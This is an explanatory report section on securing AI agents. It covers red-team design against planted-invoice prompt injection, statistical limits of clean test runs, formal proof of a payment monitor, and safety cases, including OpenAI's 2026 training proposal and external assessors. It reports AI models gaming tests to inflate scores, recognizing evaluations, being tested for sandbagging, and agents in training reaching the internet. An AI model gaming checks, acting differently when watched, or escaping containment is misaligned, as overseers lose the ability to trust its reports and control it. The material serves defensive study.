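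*Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses that linking an agent to a person doesn't require making the person's name public. A trusted provider could hold the name and release it only after an incident. But if the agent shows the same ID number everywhere, websites can still compare records to work out which clinics, shops and news sites one person's agent has visited. Using a different number for each website would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to carry the agent's reputation from one website to another.

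Certification could also exclude people who build their own agents, if large websites admit only certified agents and the tests are expensive. A company can avoid this problem among its own agents because it controls all of them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes such closed systems from open ones, where agents from many developers meet. Open systems need shared protocols, checks on the resources agents use, some form of governance, and a way to register and find agents, which lets whoever runs the registry decide who can take part.

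Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. Limiting identifiers to these cases would reduce the burden they impose. A website could let anonymous agents read its public pages and ask for identification only when an agent places an order.

### Training agents to cooperate

Credentials restrict what agents can do to one another but don't make them cooperate. Researchers have used trial and error to train groups of simpler agents to cooperate, an approach called multi-agent reinforcement learning. In some methods, agents learn to reward one another for helpful behaviour, and in others, an agent learns to influence what its partners learn. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found no real transfer of these methods to agents built on language models.

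One difficulty is that the methods assume partners that keep learning as they interact. Tomašev and colleagues note that current language models don't readily support continual learning, so one agent has little opportunity to shape another's long-term behaviour. Some methods also need a designer who can change every agent's goals or give them all the same learning algorithm. A company can do this for its own agents but not for its suppliers' agents. Payments between agents would also require infrastructure that lets each agent observe what the others did and reward them for it.

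Learning becomes harder as more agents take part, because it is unclear whose action led to the result. If five agents each take 100 steps before an order arrives late, any of the 500 steps may have caused the delay. A real order can't be replayed millions of times to find the cause, as a simulated game can. Agents that have learned to work with familiar partners may also fail with new ones, as the models with different driving rules did.

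People don't always want agents to cooperate, either. An agent that has learned to work well with any other agent might also help a competitor's agent keep prices high. Its training would have to teach it when to cooperate and when to compete, and the right choice depends on the interests of people outside the group, such as customers, which the agents' rewards may not include.

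## Testing, proof and safety cases

A company that lets the payment agent order transfers needs reason to believe that its controls work. It can hire people to attack the system, prove that a piece of code obeys a stated rule, or write out its evidence as an argument that others can criticize. Showing that a control will work takes far more evidence than showing that it can fail, which takes only one successful attack.

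### Designing an attack

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the team could attack more of the system.

| What the team attacks | What a clean result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model rarely obeys the planted text used in the test | Tools, passwords and the monitor |
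| The model and its scaffold | Planted text rarely leads to a forbidden tool call | The company's network, supplier register and staff |
| The whole system | The team couldn't move money in the time it had | Attackers with more time, access or skill |

The team also has to imitate the right attacker. Dehghantanha distinguishes five kinds: an outsider who can only send the agent messages, someone who controls a document it reads, a supplier of software it depends on, an insider, and an attacker who has taken over a service it trusts. A team that only sends false invoices imitates at most the first two, and could miss a tampered software package or an employee who edits the supplier register.

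Gekker and colleagues want written specifications that set a red team's size, expertise, starting access and length of engagement according to the attacker it imitates. Companies can already buy exercises that imitate persistent criminals, but no commercial team can fully imitate a well-resourced state. To make up the difference, a specification could have testers start with an employee's password, access to the buildings and full knowledge of the system. It could also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent faults, and require the team to attack again afterward, because a repair can fail quickly, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

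Allowing more computation can also change a test's result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so a failed attack at 10 million tokens is weak evidence that an attacker with ten times as many would also fail.

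OpenAI wants test reports to specify the claim under test, the model, tools and safeguards involved, the budget, and the checks for misleading results. Such checks changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, which was about 13 hours at first. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. Much of its advice makes tests harsher, for instance by giving the model the best available tools, but it also warns that testers with too large a budget can overstate a danger.

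### What a series of clean runs can show

Suppose the company runs the payment agent *n* times on test invoices, and it never makes a forbidden payment. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If an agent completes *n* independent test runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and more if the agent fails during testing.

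| Failures in *n* runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 105,000 |

The company has to choose the number of runs before it begins. If it restarts the count after every failure without fixing the cause, it will eventually complete a series without a failure by luck. At a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a series of 30,000 runs has about a 5% chance of having no failures, so the chance of at least one such series in 20 attempts is 64%.

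Running a ten-minute task 30,000 times takes 5,000 hours of machine time, or about two days on 100 machines. For a 16-hour task, the same number of runs takes 480,000 hours, or 20 days on 1,000 machines. Even this much testing supports only a modest claim, because an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day and fails once in 10,000 still makes a forbidden payment every ten days on average.

Repeating the same tests lowers the bound less than the formula implies. If the 30,000 runs consist of 300 invoices processed 100 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the invoice, the company has effectively tested about 300 cases. The bound is then closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

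### When the bound doesn't carry over to real use

The formula applies only if real use resembles the test, and real use stops resembling it when someone attacks the agent. Suppose one wording in a million gets the agent to make a forbidden payment every time. A test with 30,000 random wordings has a 3% chance of including that wording, but an attacker who finds it by trial and error can put it in every invoice.

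Changing the system also weakens the inference. If the company adds a tool or installs a new model, its 30,000 clean runs came from an agent it no longer uses. Changes to the scaffold can matter too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier material while keeping what the model needed for the task. A company therefore has to repeat at least some of its tests after each change.

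A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked for this while testing GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The tests put the model in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered at least 99.6% of questions correctly in each test, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognizing an alignment test in 52% of samples, versus 0% in a comparison condition.

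If the payment agent recognized 52% of the company's 30,000 tests and always behaved well when it did, only the other 14,400 runs would show how it behaves when it believes the work is real. The bound would weaken from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,800. If it could also recognize tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, nobody would know how many runs to count, and the tests would set no reliable bound on real use. Apollo's figure comes from one model in an unusual situation, so it isn't an estimate for payment agents. A model that recognizes a test also may not change its behaviour, and GPT-5.5 gave correct answers anyway.

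### Proving that no payment goes out without approval

A reference monitor applies the same rule whether or not the agent believes it is being tested, and the monitor's code can be short enough for engineers to reason about exactly. In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system and states a property the system should have. Software then helps find either a proof that the property always holds or a counterexample.

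Take the property that no payment goes out without a valid approval. Let *v* be the current version of a draft payment, *A* the set of versions the manager has approved, and *P* the set of versions the bank has paid. Both sets start empty, and three things can happen:

- **Edit:** the agent changes the draft, which gives *v* a new number.
- **Approve:** the manager approves the current version, which adds *v* to *A*.
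- **Pay:** if the monitor allows it, the bank pays the current version, which adds *v* to *P*.

The property is *P* ⊆ *A*, which means that every version the bank has paid is one the manager approved.

Suppose the monitor checks only that the manager has approved some version of the draft. The software finds a counterexample in which the agent writes version 1, the manager approves it, the agent changes the account number to create version 2, and the bank pays version 2. Now *P* = {2} and *A* = {1}, so the property fails.

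The programmer fixes this by having the monitor allow a payment only if *v* is in *A*. The proof shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. At the start, *P* is empty. Editing changes neither set, and approving only adds to *A*. Paying adds *v* to *P*, but only if *v* is already in *A*. The property therefore holds after any number of steps in any order. Persistent attackers and evaluation awareness do not affect this result, because the proof covers any request the agent could make at any time.

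But the proof covers only what the mathematical model includes. Because *P* is a set, it doesn't record how many times the bank paid each version, so the monitor could pay an invoice twice without breaking the property. If the manager can withdraw an approval, the engineer has to restate the property to refer to the moment of payment. The proof also assumes that the agent can't forge approvals, that every payment passes through the monitor, and that the running program matches the mathematical model. An approval counts as valid even if the manager clicked without reading the invoice.

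Gekker and colleagues suggest proving other properties of the systems around a model, such as a limit on how much data an agent can upload or the completeness of an audit log. Such proofs have required a great deal of labour and skills that few engineers have, but AI programming tools may make them much easier to produce. The AI that writes a proof doesn't need to be trustworthy, because a separate program can check every step.

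Present methods can't prove comparable properties of a large model's behaviour. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that slight changes to an image won't change how a network classifies it. A language model has billions of weights, and a proof would have to cover every email the model might receive. The proof would also need a mathematical definition of the instructions the agent should follow, which is difficult for the same reason as translating a clerk's request into a policy. An engineer can prove that the monitor blocks unapproved payments, but not that the agent will never attempt one.

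### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that also cover an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that the chance of a violation stays below a set limit.

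For the approval property, the world model consists of three steps and two sets, the specification is *P* ⊆ *A*, and the proof takes a few lines. Proving that the agent's payments never harm the company would be much harder. The world model would have to include dishonest suppliers, bank errors and the reasons a manager might approve a bad draft. The specification would have to define harm, and even accountants could disagree about whether paying early to keep a struggling supplier in business counts as harm.

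The verifier is the most developed part, since programs that check proofs already exist, but it can't correct a faulty world model. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. The real chance of harm could then be about 1%, and a stronger proof wouldn't lower it. A predictor like the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues might learn a better world model from data, but someone would still have to establish how accurate that model was.

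Engineers accept similar limits elsewhere, such as when they calculate that a bridge is safe up to a stated load. Guaranteed safe AI is most promising in similarly predictable settings, such as a closed network or a payment ledger. It is much further from use for an agent that deals with people, because they can react in ways the world model doesn't include.

### A safety case for the payment agent

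A safety case combines tests, proofs and other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

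Suppose the company's main claim is that false invoices will cost it less than 1,000 euros a year on average. The company argues that it receives about 20 false invoices a year, that the manager approves at most 1% of them, and that each approved one can cost at most 4,800 euros. The expected loss is then at most 20 × 0.01 × 4,800 = 960 euros a year. The argument depends on four supporting claims.

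| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays only versions the manager has approved | The proof that *P* ⊆ *A* | The agent has no other route to the bank | A script with its own key to the bank |
| No false invoice costs more than 4,800 euros | Tests of the payment limit | The monitor blocks second payments | An invoice the bank paid twice |
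| The manager approves at most 1% of false invoices | She rejected all 300 false drafts that testers planted | She is as careful in an ordinary week | She approves several planted drafts in a busy week |
| About 20 false invoices arrive each year | Five years of records | Attackers don't send more once an agent reads the invoices | A sharp rise in false invoices |

The manager's 1% limit comes from applying the 3/*n* rule to the 300 planted drafts. If she approved 10% of false invoices instead, the expected loss would be 9,600 euros a year, and the main claim would fail even though the proof about the monitor was still correct.

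Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the defeaters in a worked example for advanced AI. One claim in the example is that supervised agents can't cause harm unless they can hide their actions as skilfully as the most capable people. The defeater is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it hides nothing. The paper rates it "high" and lists it as unresolved.

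According to the paper, an unresolved defeater means that the safety case needs more evidence or a better argument, not that it will fail. This is reasonable while people are drafting the case. But before anyone uses it to approve an agent, they should decide which defeaters can remain open. Otherwise, known dangers may stay on the list without anyone acting on them.

The worked example relies mainly on controls and other safeguards. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the separate argument that the AI isn't capable enough to cause harm. That argument also needs revising most often, because each new model can make it out of date.

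### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documents should ideally amount to safety cases, but calls this an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is difficult to foresee.

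The proposed safety cases cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes and store agents' records where nobody could alter them. They would also track how often models recognize that they are being tested, and would set thresholds that block further work. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use by staff or customers.

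*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, explains how the review procedure gives several people a chance to object. Another member of staff looks for gaps in the safety case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a previously unknown vulnerability, undermines the case, the company has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

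Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to act in late May 2026, when an internal team noticed that agents in training had reached the internet. That discovery would have disproved any claim that the sandbox contained them. Having several vetoes may add less protection than expected, because all the reviewers work for the same company and may face the same pressure to release a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage of development or use. OpenAI now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. It also tests its isolation measures continually by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests address the weaknesses behind the Hugging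 Face attack, but OpenAI designs them and reports the results itself.

### Who would check a safety case

The guidelines would open safety cases to OpenAI's internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to verify the cases. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating auditors and keeping auditing separate from paid advice, so that auditors don't depend on the company they examine. They also want governments to be able to make spot checks. They point to the US nuclear regulator as a model for continuous checking, since it stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor.

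OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements and quotes the parties. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other claims, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Depending on the task, assessors can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and can talk to some staff.

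This access is enough to test many claims about the models, but not to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. None of the four assessments covers that question, and the assessors can't read the staff's Slack messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged access comparable to an employee's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from that pledge. They have their own dispute with the company, but the published terms support their point about access.

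Publication restrictions also limit what outsiders can learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. For an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the model's unedited chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

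Assessors need different access depending on the claim they are checking. To check containment, they have to attack the sandbox with the models it is supposed to hold. To check monitoring, they need a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm. To check that a company pauses training when it should, they need incident records and the messages in which staff decided what to do. Gekker and colleagues propose vetted assessors and several levels of disclosure, so that companies can protect trade secrets without narrowing the investigation.

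It is also unclear who could stop a run if a safety case failed. OpenAI later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but it didn't say how to enforce this. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This body could agree on common measures, but it could stop a run only if the developers or a government gave it that power.
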